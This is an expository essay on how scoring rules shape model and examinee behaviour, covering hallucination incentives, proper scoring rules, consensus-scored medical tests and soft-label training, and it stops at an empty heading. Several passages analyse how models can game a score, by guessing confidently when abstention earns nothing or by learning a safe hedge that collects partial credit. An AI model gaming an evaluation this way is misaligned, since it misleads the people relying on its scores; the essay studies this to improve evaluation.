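Whether a model can improve its score by answering "I don't know" depends on how much credit that answer gets. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" no credit. They compare the models to students who guess in an exam when a blank earns nothing.

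Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right is better than declining. With a penalty of 1 it is 50%, with a penalty of 3 it is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

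Kalai and colleagues prove a more general form of the zero-penalty result. If the grader marks every reply 0 or 1 and always marks abstentions 0, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. The proof relies only on the fact that at least one answer in a finite list must be correct, so at least one has a chance above zero. The result doesn't apply to VizWiz, where "unanswerable" can match the annotators' answers and earn credit.

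Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Some exams for people have done better. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers, and candidates knew about the penalty.

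As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their argument published in *Nature*, tests this on four frontier models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. Each model was made to answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. When the question didn't mention scoring, this precaution reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a rubric equivalent to losing one point per error, the precaution raised every model's score, including from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

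Stating the penalty did not make the models good at judging when to decline. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so declining every question would have earned them more. Kalai and colleagues also concede that questions without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

### Declining when people disagree

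Kalai and colleagues consider questions with a correct answer that the model may not know. On a contested question, a model can know exactly how people voted and still have no answer that everyone agrees with, so declining earns more only when the credit for it exceeds the expected credit for the best answer.

If declining earns 0.75, the model should decline the flying question under proportion scoring, because the best answer earns 0.60. It should do so even though it isn't missing any knowledge. It would also decline every other question whose most popular answer has less than 75% of the vote. A reader of the scores couldn't tell whether the model declined because it didn't know or because people disagreed.

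Under capped credit, "no" earns 0.995 on average, so "I don't know" would have to earn more than that to be the better choice. Giving credit for "I don't know" would therefore do almost nothing to stop a model from picking a side on the flying question.

### Forecasts that reward honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast does better on average than an honest one, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between the majority answer and a safe one. The rule is strictly proper if every dishonest forecast does worse on average. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in a 1950 paper, and McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

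Brier's rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Let p be the true share of people who would say yes, and x the model's forecast of that share. When one randomly chosen person answers, the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when x equals p. On the flying question, where p is 0.4, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24, an even forecast has 0.25, and a fully certain "no" has 0.40.

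Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. Its expected value is

−p log x − (1 − p) log(1 − x)

This is the loss used to train Teney and colleagues' 2017 VQA model, except that a vote share replaces the credit, so it is lowest at x = p. For any number of answers, the extra loss from a dishonest forecast equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

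A rule can also be proper but not very useful. Mode scoring of a yes/no question amounts to zero–one loss, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast earns the best expected score, but so does every other forecast on the same side of 50%.

Strictly proper rules agree on the best forecast but can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. Suppose that 10% of people hold a minority view, and one model forecasts 1% while another forecasts 22%. The first has the better Brier score because it is 9 points away rather than 12. The second has the better log loss, which is 0.05 worse than that of a 10% forecast, compared with 0.14 worse for the first. Log loss penalizes forecasts close to zero much more heavily, and a forecast of exactly zero incurs an infinite penalty if even one person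 gives that answer. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that critics have objected to this lack of an upper limit. The missing limit is an advantage for anyone worried about minority views disappearing, although one careless annotator can also trigger the infinite penalty.

### Manhattan distance with few annotators

Researchers usually compare a forecast with the vote shares of a small group of annotators. These shares vary from one group to the next, and the distance measure used for the comparison determines whether an honest forecast still earns the best score on average.

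It does under the Brier score. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a version that sums the squared differences between predicted and observed shares. With n annotators, the expected squared difference for one answer is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Using fewer annotators increases the second term but leaves the best forecast at p. The best forecast under log loss is also p, because the loss against a soft label is the average of the losses against the individual votes. Even one annotator per question is enough to make the true shares the best forecast, if that annotator is chosen at random.

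Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences instead. With two answers, it is twice the absolute difference between the forecast and observed shares of either answer. The best forecast is therefore the same as for absolute distance earlier: the median of the shares that researchers might observe. That median can be far from the true share.

Suppose that 20% of people hold the minority view and researchers ask three of them at random. The minority's observed share is

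- 0 with probability 0.8³ = 0.512
- ⅓ with probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384
- ⅔ with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096
- 1 with probability 0.2³ = 0.008

All three people side with the majority 51.2% of the time, so the median share holding the minority view is zero. A model therefore does best by forecasting that nobody holds that view, even if it has correctly estimated that one person in five does. That forecast has an expected distance of 0.400, compared with 0.410 for the honest forecast of 20%.

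The difference is tiny here because 51.2% is barely more than half. When the minority is 10%, all three annotators side with the majority 72.9% of the time. Forecasting zero for the minority then gives an expected distance of 0.20, while the honest forecast of 10% gives 0.29, which is nearly 50% larger.

The best forecast is zero whenever there is a more than 50% chance that no annotator gives the minority answer. With three annotators, this is the case when the minority is below 20.6%. The cut-off is 12.9% with five annotators, 6.7% with ten and 0.7% with 100. Five is about the usual number for the irony data that Leonardelli and colleagues scored this way.

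Above the cut-off, the best forecast is a share that the group could produce. Three annotators can't split 60 to 40, so the best forecast for a minority of 40% is one third, which is too low. The best forecast can also be too high. With four annotators, it is 25% for a minority of 20%. Manhattan distance therefore removes the smallest minorities altogether, but it understates some larger ones and overstates others.

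With 100 annotators, the best forecast is always within one percentage point of the true share. For a 20% minority, it is 20%. Forecasting zero for that minority has an expected distance of 0.40, about six times that of forecasting 20%.

With more than two answers, the best forecast still puts all the probability on the majority answer if the majority is large enough. With three annotators, a majority of at least 79.4% is enough, however many other answers share the remainder. With a smaller majority, the best forecast can give some probability to the other answers.

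Two papers seem to disagree about whether total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance, is a proper scoring rule. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) say it is, and use it to compare forecasts with human votes in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Waghmare and Ziegel say it does not correspond to one. If researchers knew the true shares, only an honest forecast would have a distance of zero, and the measure would work as Baan and colleagues intend. When researchers know only a sample, the measure can favour a dishonest forecast. Baan and colleagues used data with 100 votes per item, which makes the problem negligible there, and they point out that most datasets have too few annotators to give reliable shares.

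### Wasserstein distance on a scale

Using Wasserstein distance for ratings doesn't avoid the problem. It compares the forecast share of annotators below each gap between neighbouring ratings with the observed share. On a scale with steps of one, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. The best forecast therefore matches the median of the observed share below each gap.

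Suppose 60% of people choose 3 on a five-point scale and 10% choose each of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The true shares of people below the four gaps between ratings are 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. With three annotators, the median observed shares are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which correspond to a forecast of 100% on 3. This forecast has the lowest expected distance, 0.60 compared with 0.70 for the honest forecast, even though it gives no weight to the 40% of people who chose another rating.

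The loss is larger than with two answers because no gap has more than 20% of people on its smaller side. The people on each side of the middle are too few to appear reliably in a group of three, though the two sides together make up 40% of the population.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe a strictly proper alternative for numerical outcomes, the continuous ranked probability score, which is the most popular score for such forecasts in meteorology. It squares the differences between cumulative shares instead of taking their absolute values, so it amounts to a Brier score at every gap. As with the Brier score, honest forecasts therefore score best with any number of annotators, and the best forecast in the example is the true 10%, 10%, 60%, 10% and 10%.

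### How far models follow the incentives

A best response shows which behavior a score encourages, but a trained model may never learn that behavior. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that lower its loss on the training data. It can stop early or settle on a poor solution. The model also may not have learned how many people hold each view. If it can't distinguish questions with a 5% minority from questions with a 30% minority, it will give both the same forecast.

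Developers also often train on one score and test on another. Credit for a single answer changes only when the model switches answers, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and developers tend to train with a smoother measure such as log loss. A model trained this way on soft labels may have learned that 40% of people would say yes. If it then has to give one answer and picks the most probable, "yes" is lost because of how the answer was picked, not because of the training objective. Training on human preferences changes the objective again, since the model then maximises a learned estimate of what people prefer.

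A score that developers use only for evaluation can't change a model directly, but it can influence which models they keep. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. The strength of this influence depends on the size of the scoring advantage. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with a 20% minority and three annotators, a model that always forecast zero would usually beat an honest one on Manhattan distance, but the honest model would win about one time in five. With 10% minorities, the honest model would almost never win.

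In the table, "calculation" marks results worked out from the definitions of the scores, and a name marks a published result.

| Scoring rule | Best response | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode scoring | The answer most likely to be the most common | 60% no, 40% yes: always "no" | Calculation |
| Proportion scoring | The answer with the largest expected vote share | Always "no" earns 0.60, answering as people do 0.52 | Calculation |
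| Capped credit, ten annotators | The answer with the highest expected credit, often a safe one | "No" earns 0.995, "yes" 0.93 | Calculation |
| Absolute distance on a scale | The median | 60% at 1, 40% at 5: answer 1 | Gneiting |
| Squared distance on a scale | The mean | Half at 1, half at 5: answer 3 | Gneiting |
| Right or wrong, no credit for declining | Always guess | Any chance of being right is enough | Kalai and colleagues |
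| Right or wrong, errors cost L | Guess if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L) | L = 3: guess above 75% | Kalai and colleagues |
| Log loss or Brier score, one random vote | The true shares | 60% no, 40% yes | Waghmare and Ziegel |
| Log loss or Brier score, observed shares | The true shares, with any number of annotators | 20% minority, three annotators: forecast 20% | Calculation |
| Manhattan distance, two answers | The median of the possible observed shares | 20% minority, three annotators: forecast 0 | Calculation |
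| Wasserstein distance on a scale | The median observed share below each gap | 10/10/60/10/10, three annotators: 100% on the middle | Calculation |
| Continuous ranked probability score | The true shares | 10/10/60/10/10: the same | Waghmare and Ziegel |

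## Does hedging pay in human tests that are scored by consensus?

Psychologists and medical educators have scored people by consensus for decades, and some have checked whether examinees could raise their scores by hedging. Much of this work has focused on two tests. In the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), people judge, for example, which emotions a face expresses. In the script concordance test, medical students and doctors judge how new information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis.

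The original MSCEIT used proportion scoring based on votes from a panel of experts (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*).

The script concordance test also relies on experts' votes, but converts them into credit differently. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an item in which a 63-year-old woman has weakness on her left side and the doctor suspects a stroke. The examinee then learns that the patient uses a vaginal oestrogen cream once a day, and rates the effect on the diagnosis from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) to +2 (certain or almost certain). An answer of 0 means a stroke is neither more nor less likely than before.

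The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives the example of a panel of ten in which seven experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0. These answers earn 7/7 = 1, 2/7 = 0.29 and 1/7 = 0.14, and the two negative answers earn nothing. The most popular answer always earns a full point, however few experts chose it. If a panel splits six to four, the minority's answer earns 0.67, compared with 0.4 under proportion scoring.

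For an examinee who doesn't know which way a finding points, 0 is a safe answer, like "animal" for the blurred photograph. Suppose five experts say +1, four say 0 and one says +2, or the signs are reversed, and both cases are equally likely. Answering +1 earns 0.5 on average, while answering 0 earns 0.8 in either case. The scorer can't distinguish this hedge from knowledge, because an examinee who knows that the finding is irrelevant would also answer 0.

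### An examinee who always answers 0

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed results from an earlier test and found that someone who chose the midpoint for every item would have beaten most of the real examinees. Avoiding both ends of the scale would also have raised scores drastically. They traced both effects to the test's format and the way test makers select items, which together make extreme answers earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. A candidate who tends to use the ends of the scale therefore loses marks for a habit unrelated to clinical reasoning. Lineberry and colleagues advised against this scoring method.

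Lubarsky and colleagues objected that the reanalysis used a single test with a panel of only eight experts. Earlier work had found that high-stakes tests need at least 15 experts, and that scores become much less reliable with fewer than ten. For three published tests with larger panels, Lubarsky and colleagues calculated the score from always answering 0 and the average score from 100 sets of random answers.

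| Test | Experts on panel | Real examinees' mean | Always 0 | Random answers | "Always 0" compared with the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 | −0.73 |
| Neurology | 16 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 | −1.7 |
| General surgery | 21 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 | −2.2 |

A simulated examinee who always answered 0 scored much higher than guessing among the five options would, but lower than the average real examinee. If the pass mark were two standard deviations below the mean, a common choice, the simulated examinee would pass two of the three tests. In radiation oncology, the simulated examinee scored about the same as the clerks (medical students on clinical placements), who answered in earnest and averaged 51.6.

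The differences in the last column come mostly from who took each test. The simulated examinee's score hardly varied, but 70 of the 108 people who took the radiation oncology test were clerks, while the surgery test had only residents (doctors training in a specialty). Always answering 0 scores about two standard deviations below the residents' mean on all three tests. On the radiation oncology test, it scores about as well as a clerk.

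Lubarsky and colleagues overstate the match when they say that their finding replicates the earlier one. Always answering 0 beat most examinees in Lineberry and colleagues' data. If scores followed a bell curve, it would have beaten only about a quarter of examinees in radiation oncology, and fewer on the other two tests. The small panel may explain part of this difference, though the tests also differed in other ways. With larger panels, always answering 0 still beat guessing.

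Reducing the scale to three points wouldn't help with guessing. With three points, random answers scored 43.7, 50.9 and 53.8 on the three tests, so Lubarsky and colleagues recommend keeping five.

### Do real examinees hedge?

Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the strategy. Examinees answered 0 between 22% and 28% of the time, depending on the test and their level of training, and the experts did so between 23% and 31% of the time. But these are group averages, so some people may still have chosen 0 whenever they were unsure.

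In *The script concordance test*, a commentary on the study, Custers (2018) thinks that people probably do have this tendency, because 0 seems the least risky choice. Custers also points out that a weak student could do better than the simulated examinee by answering the few items they were confident about and choosing 0 for the rest. By the radiation oncology figures, a student who knew the panel's favourite answer to half the items and chose 0 for the others would score about (100 + 52.2)/2 = 76, assuming the two halves were alike. That is higher than the residents' average of 71.2 and the score of about 68 that the student would get by guessing on the unknown half.

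To study how students reach their answers, Wan and colleagues had 209 medical students write down their reasoning before answering each item in an online practice test. The reasoning agreed with the experts' for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit and 696 of the 700 that earned partial credit. This is good evidence that students who have to explain themselves reason about the case, but weaker evidence about hedging in a real exam, because the practice test gave students little reason to hedge and the written explanations made hedging harder.

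People can be taught to exploit a rating scale. In *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests in the college admission process*, Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006) used videos to teach undergraduates strategies for raising their scores on two tests of practical judgment. On one of the tests, trainees could gain more than one standard deviation just by avoiding extreme answers.

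### Removing the items that reward 0

Always answering 0 earns a full point only on items where 0 was the panel's most popular answer. The radiation oncology test had 22 such items, about a quarter of the total, so Lubarsky and colleagues removed them one at a time and recalculated everyone's scores. In this calculation, the simulated examinee who always answered 0 scored 0.90 standard deviations below the mean with all 22 items included. With six left, it scored 2.08 below and would have failed. The test's internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, fell only from 0.904 to 0.868.

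Even with no items left on which most experts had chosen 0, the simulated examinee earned 27.7 points through partial credit, because some experts had chosen 0 on the remaining items. The average real examinee earned 47.7 points.

The remedy also makes the test worse. Doctors need to recognise when a finding has no bearing on a diagnosis, and the items that Lubarsky and colleagues removed are the ones that test this. Test makers already write roughly 1.5 times as many items as they need because some turn out badly, and discarding more would narrow the range of medicine that a test covers. Custers adds that students who take such tests repeatedly would notice that 0 rarely scores well and start avoiding it, which would replace one strategy with another.

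Custers's more basic complaint is that examinees lose marks for answers that some of the experts also gave, and nobody tells them why, because the experts don't have to defend their choices. Custers would keep the test for teaching and competitions, but not for exams that decide a student's future.

### When a smaller group answers differently

Examinees can also lose marks because their group tends to answer differently from the people who supplied the key. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) compared how mode scoring and proportion scoring treat such groups. These were the two most promising of five consensus methods that MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) tried in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*.

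Consider a question with four options and two groups of people:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Under mode scoring, group A averages 0.50 if its own members supply the key, since half of them chose option 1. If both groups contribute to the key and group B is much larger, option 2 becomes correct and group A's average falls to 0.25. If group A is much larger, group B averages 0.40 instead of 0.60. A group can never gain from another group's key, because its own key already gives the point to the answer its members chose most often. Barchard and Russell conclude that nobody should use mode scoring to make decisions about individuals or groups.

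Proportion scoring can work out differently. With its own key, group A averages

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.34375

and with group B's key it averages

(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.6) = 0.35

Group A scores slightly higher with the other group's key, even though the groups have different favourite answers. If group B had split evenly between options 1 and 2, group A would have averaged 0.375. Barchard and Russell therefore see no reason to expect smaller groups to score lower in general, and they recommend proportion scoring.

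That conclusion is too favourable, as group B's scores in the same example show. Group B averages 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 with its own key and 0.35 with group A's, so it loses 0.17 while group A gains less than 0.01. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the shares of the two groups that choose option j, the losses from swapping keys always add up to

(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a_J − b_J)²

where J is the number of options. This total is never negative, and it is zero only when both groups answer identically. A particular small group may gain under proportion scoring, as group A does, but on average groups lose when the key comes from people who answer differently.

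The loss is easiest to see when each group is unanimous. Suppose 70% of the people whose answers make up the scoring key belong to a group that always gives one answer, and 30% to a group that always gives another. Proportion scoring gives members of the two groups 0.70 and 0.30, while mode scoring gives them 1 and 0. Barchard and Russell consider such a split unlikely on most tests of ability, but possible where answers depend on values, beliefs or interests. Answers to many contested questions do depend on these.

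They also considered two ways to fix mode scoring. Test makers could score each group with its own key and then equalise the averages, but this assumes that all groups are equally knowledgeable, and using sex or ethnicity to score a job applicant may be illegal. They could also base the key on experts' answers, but experts may disagree along the same lines as everyone else, and the key would then put the smaller camp of experts at a disadvantage instead.

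### Why the MSCEIT changed its key

The makers of the MSCEIT have since stopped scoring by vote share. Mayer and colleagues first argued that the general public could supply the answer key because emotional expressions and language had evolved. Critics replied that such a key might fail to identify people who understand emotions unusually well. The criticism continued after the switch to experts' votes.

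For the new version, the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues argue for veridical scoring, which uses a key of answers shown to be correct, as established intelligence tests do. To make the key, they gave eight psychologists manuals summarising the relevant research and had them mark every option of 159 questions as worth full, partial or no credit. The psychologists then discussed their disagreements, and the test makers dropped questions that had no clear answer. They rejected taking the key from a single theory of emotion, because not everyone would accept the theory and it might not fit the evidence perfectly.

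The resulting key is still the agreed judgement of eight people, so calling it "veridical" overstates what the procedure can guarantee. It is better than a vote count in one respect, since the experts had to consult evidence and listen to each other's reasons. A split panel now leads to a discussion or a discarded question instead of partial credit. The drawback is that the test can't include questions on which informed people continue to disagree.

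Mayer and colleagues also changed the answer format. Most of the original test used rating scales, and some people habitually choose higher or lower ratings whatever they are judging, which affected their scores. The MSCEIT 2 relies mainly on multiple choice and ranking. For ratings of faces, where the habit persisted, they adjusted each person's score for their typical response. The script concordance test has no such correction for people who favour the middle or the ends of its scale.

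### From examinees to models

Language models have also taken the script concordance test. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues that used 750 questions from ten sets of tests. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Always answering 0 earned roughly the same as Gemini on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, though the questions were different, so the comparison is loose. The models did not adopt this safe strategy, and those tuned for reasoning overused strong, definitive answers. McCoy and colleagues criticise the models for failing to recognise when new information should change nothing.

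*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier report on the benchmark, states that nine of the ten sets were previously unreleased, so these models had probably not trained on the test. Their answers show how models behave when nobody has optimised them for this score. Training on it would probably change that behaviour.

A safe answer earns a model the same partial credit as it earns a person, and a key taken mostly from one group of annotators favours that group's answers in both cases. But the fact that real examinees rarely exploit the scoring doesn't mean that models will rarely do so. A medical student sits an exam a few times, doesn't see the key beforehand and has other reasons to learn medicine. Training can compare a model's answers with the key thousands of times and reinforce whatever earns credit, so a model could learn to answer 0 when it is unsure without any intention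 of gaming the test. Removing the items that reward 0 might not prevent exploitation for long, because a model retrained on the new items could learn to avoid 0, just as Custers expects students to do.

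## What do models learn when the target is the whole distribution of human answers?

Log loss rewards a model for forecasting the true vote shares. Researchers have tested how closely trained models match those shares, first on photographs with a right answer and later on questions where people's judgements differ.

### From votes to gradients

Suppose that two of three annotators call a comment sexist. Soft-label training then works as follows:

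1. Researchers turn the votes into shares, ⅔ for "sexist" and ⅓ for "not sexist".
2. The model reads the comment and computes a raw score for each answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. A loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the shares.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss.

If q is the probability that the model gives to "sexist", the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

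loss = −[⅔ × log q + ⅓ × log(1 − q)]

This is log loss averaged over the three votes. It is lowest when q is ⅔, where it is still 0.64, because no forecast can perfectly fit three votes that disagree. Some researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts this minimum so that a forecast of ⅔ scores 0. That minimum doesn't depend on the model, so both losses train it the same way.

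The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score for "sexist" is q − ⅔, the forecast minus the target. Gradient descent lowers the score when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. The table shows what happens to a model that currently gives "sexist" 90%.

| Target for the 2–1 split | Target for "sexist" | Slope at q = 0.9 | Effect on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | −0.10 | Rises towards 1 |
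| Hard label with 10% smoothing | 0.95 | −0.05 | Rises towards 0.95 |
| Soft label | 0.67 | +0.23 | Falls towards 0.67 |

The hard label and the soft label push the model in opposite directions on the same comment. Training on the three votes one at a time has the same average effect as training on the soft label. The two votes for "sexist" each have a slope of −0.1 and the vote against has a slope of 0.9, so the average is 0.23.

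The middle row shows uniform label smoothing, a common way to keep models from becoming overconfident. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all the answers. A comment that all three annotators called sexist would get the same 0.95, so smoothing makes the model less confident everywhere without teaching it where people disagree. With ten categories, a smoothed label for a photograph of a cat gives "truck" as much probability as "dog", although people are far more likely to mistake a cat for a dog.

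### CIFAR-10H

An early large-scale test used pictures. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected votes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories such as cat, dog and truck, for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to make out. Online workers sorted 200 images each, which produced 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The researchers called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

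They trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on these images, once with the official hard labels and once with the vote shares. With vote shares, average accuracy on the 50,000 other images in CIFAR-10 rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of animal, such as zebras labeled as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Every network improved on every test set. Confidence changed more than accuracy. Networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

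Peterson and colleagues also tested whether any soft label would work equally well. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further with different targets. For one network, PyramidNet, the cross-entropy against human votes was 0.51 after more training on hard labels and 0.49 with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. It was 0.36 with one soft label per category and 0.28 with a separate soft label for each image. Hard labels drawn at random from the human votes also gave 0.28, as expected from the arithmetic of the slopes.

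Training on the vote shares brought PyramidNet closer to people's answers, but its loss against the official labels was slightly higher than after more training on hard labels (0.13 compared with 0.11). On one set of new images resembling CIFAR-10, it had a slightly lower loss when trained with one soft label per category (0.32) than with one per image (0.35).

Later work has confirmed that soft labels bring models closer to people's votes, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, cite two studies in which models trained on soft labels did better than models trained on hard ones. The 2026 study of sexist comments described below found no clear difference in how well the two kinds of model predicted the majority label. Its conditions were very different from those of CIFAR-10H, which has 51 votes per image and a right answer for each,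 and where people disagreed mostly because the pictures were poor. A vote for "dog" on a picture of a cat carries information about what the picture looks like, while a vote that a comment is sexist may reveal more about the voter.

### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) has asked teams to predict vote shares. Leonardelli and colleagues report that more than 100 teams downloaded the data for the first edition, but few took part. That edition mixed language and image tasks, and only one of them, detecting humour, was subjective. The second edition, in 2023, received predictions from thirty groups. It dropped images and focused on offensive language, including misogyny and hate speech, where the organisers thought a majority label made much less sense.

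The 2025 edition, the source of the sarcasm and alien examples, had four datasets and two tasks. In the soft-label task, teams predicted the vote shares. In the perspectivist task, they predicted each annotator's answer, and a model that does this is called a perspectivist model. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the best soft-label result on each dataset with a baseline that gives every item the most common distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better.

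| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Distance | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| MultiPICo | Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Paraphrase Detection | Similarity of two questions, from −5 to 5 | 500 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| VariErr NLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | 500 | Manhattan, adapted for multiple labels | 0.233 | 0.595 |

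With two answers, the Manhattan distance counts every error twice. After halving it, the best system on irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average and the baseline by 26. This improvement is better than it looks because no system could realistically have reached zero error. Each reply had only about five annotators, and the split in such a small group varies by chance. Someone who knew that exactly 30% of people would find a reply ironic would still miss the shares in a random group of five by a distance of 0.35 on average, or about 17 percentage points.

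The much larger gains on the two small datasets need some caution too, because each test set had only 50 items. The same four people also annotated every item in each dataset, so teams had plenty of evidence about how each person judged.

### Why the organisers dropped cross-entropy

Earlier editions of LeWiDi scored forecasts with cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues switched to Manhattan and Wasserstein distance because *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi and colleagues, 2024) had found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties. Rizzi and colleagues considered Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for questions with two answers, but warned that none of the measures they examined compared forecasts fairly for questions with more than two.

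Average cross-entropy depends on how much people disagreed as well as on how good the forecasts were, so comparing averages across datasets means little. For example, a perfect forecast for a 2–1 split scores 0.64. A forecast of 60% for an answer that everyone gave is far off, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.51.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) gives another reason for avoiding it. Evaluation programs replace a forecast of zero with a tiny probability to prevent infinite penalties, so the score depends on which probability the programmer chose. On a 2–1 split, a forecast that gives the majority answer all the probability scores 2.3 if the replacement is one in a thousand and 4.6 if it is one in a million.

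Both complaints are fair, but Manhattan distance was not the only way to address them. With few annotators, it can favour a forecast that leaves out a minority, as calculated earlier. Euclidean distance has the same flaw on yes/no questions, where it equals the Manhattan distance divided by √2. The squared Euclidean distance, a form of the Brier score, avoids all of these problems.

PromotionGo, a team in the 2025 competition, trained its model directly on the Manhattan distance. The team entered only the soft-label task for irony and scored 0.428, a statistical tie for first place. It also enlarged the training data by translating it into nine languages and averaged the predictions of several models, so training on the distance may not explain the score. The competition results don't show whether this training led the model to leave out small minorities.

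### Predicting the people first

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's answer and then counted the predicted votes, rather than forecasting vote shares directly. The winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on each dataset and then put as many of an annotator's past answers into the prompt as would fit. These examples produced large gains, while information about the annotator's age, gender and background had a negligible effect.

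This works partly because systems in the competition predict the votes of a few particular people. A system that receives the annotators' identities can tell whether a group of five includes the person who finds everything ironic, which can't be predicted from population data alone. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict the votes of annotators it hasn't seen.

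Knowing the annotators helped less when there were many of them. On irony, with 506 annotators, Opt-ICL predicted 28.9% of individual answers wrongly. The baseline, which always gave the most frequent answer, got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that. On VariErr NLI, with four annotators, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline.

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. It showed a language model ten of an annotator's past answers and asked it to predict the next one, with no further training. The models picked up individual annotators' habits. For example, one annotator of paraphrases often gave a 0 where the others gave a negative rating, and the models tended to predict zeros for that person but never for two colleagues who rarely used them.

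Models were worse at predicting disagreement over items that look ordinary. In one exchange, someone reminisces about the days when a rupee was made of silver and worth a day's pay, and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators found the reply ironic. Ignatev and colleagues use it to illustrate the straightforward-looking items on which models often predicted that everyone would agree. They suggest that models may never fully reproduce people's disagreements, but errors by a method that was given ten answers per person are weak evidence for such a general limit.

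### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

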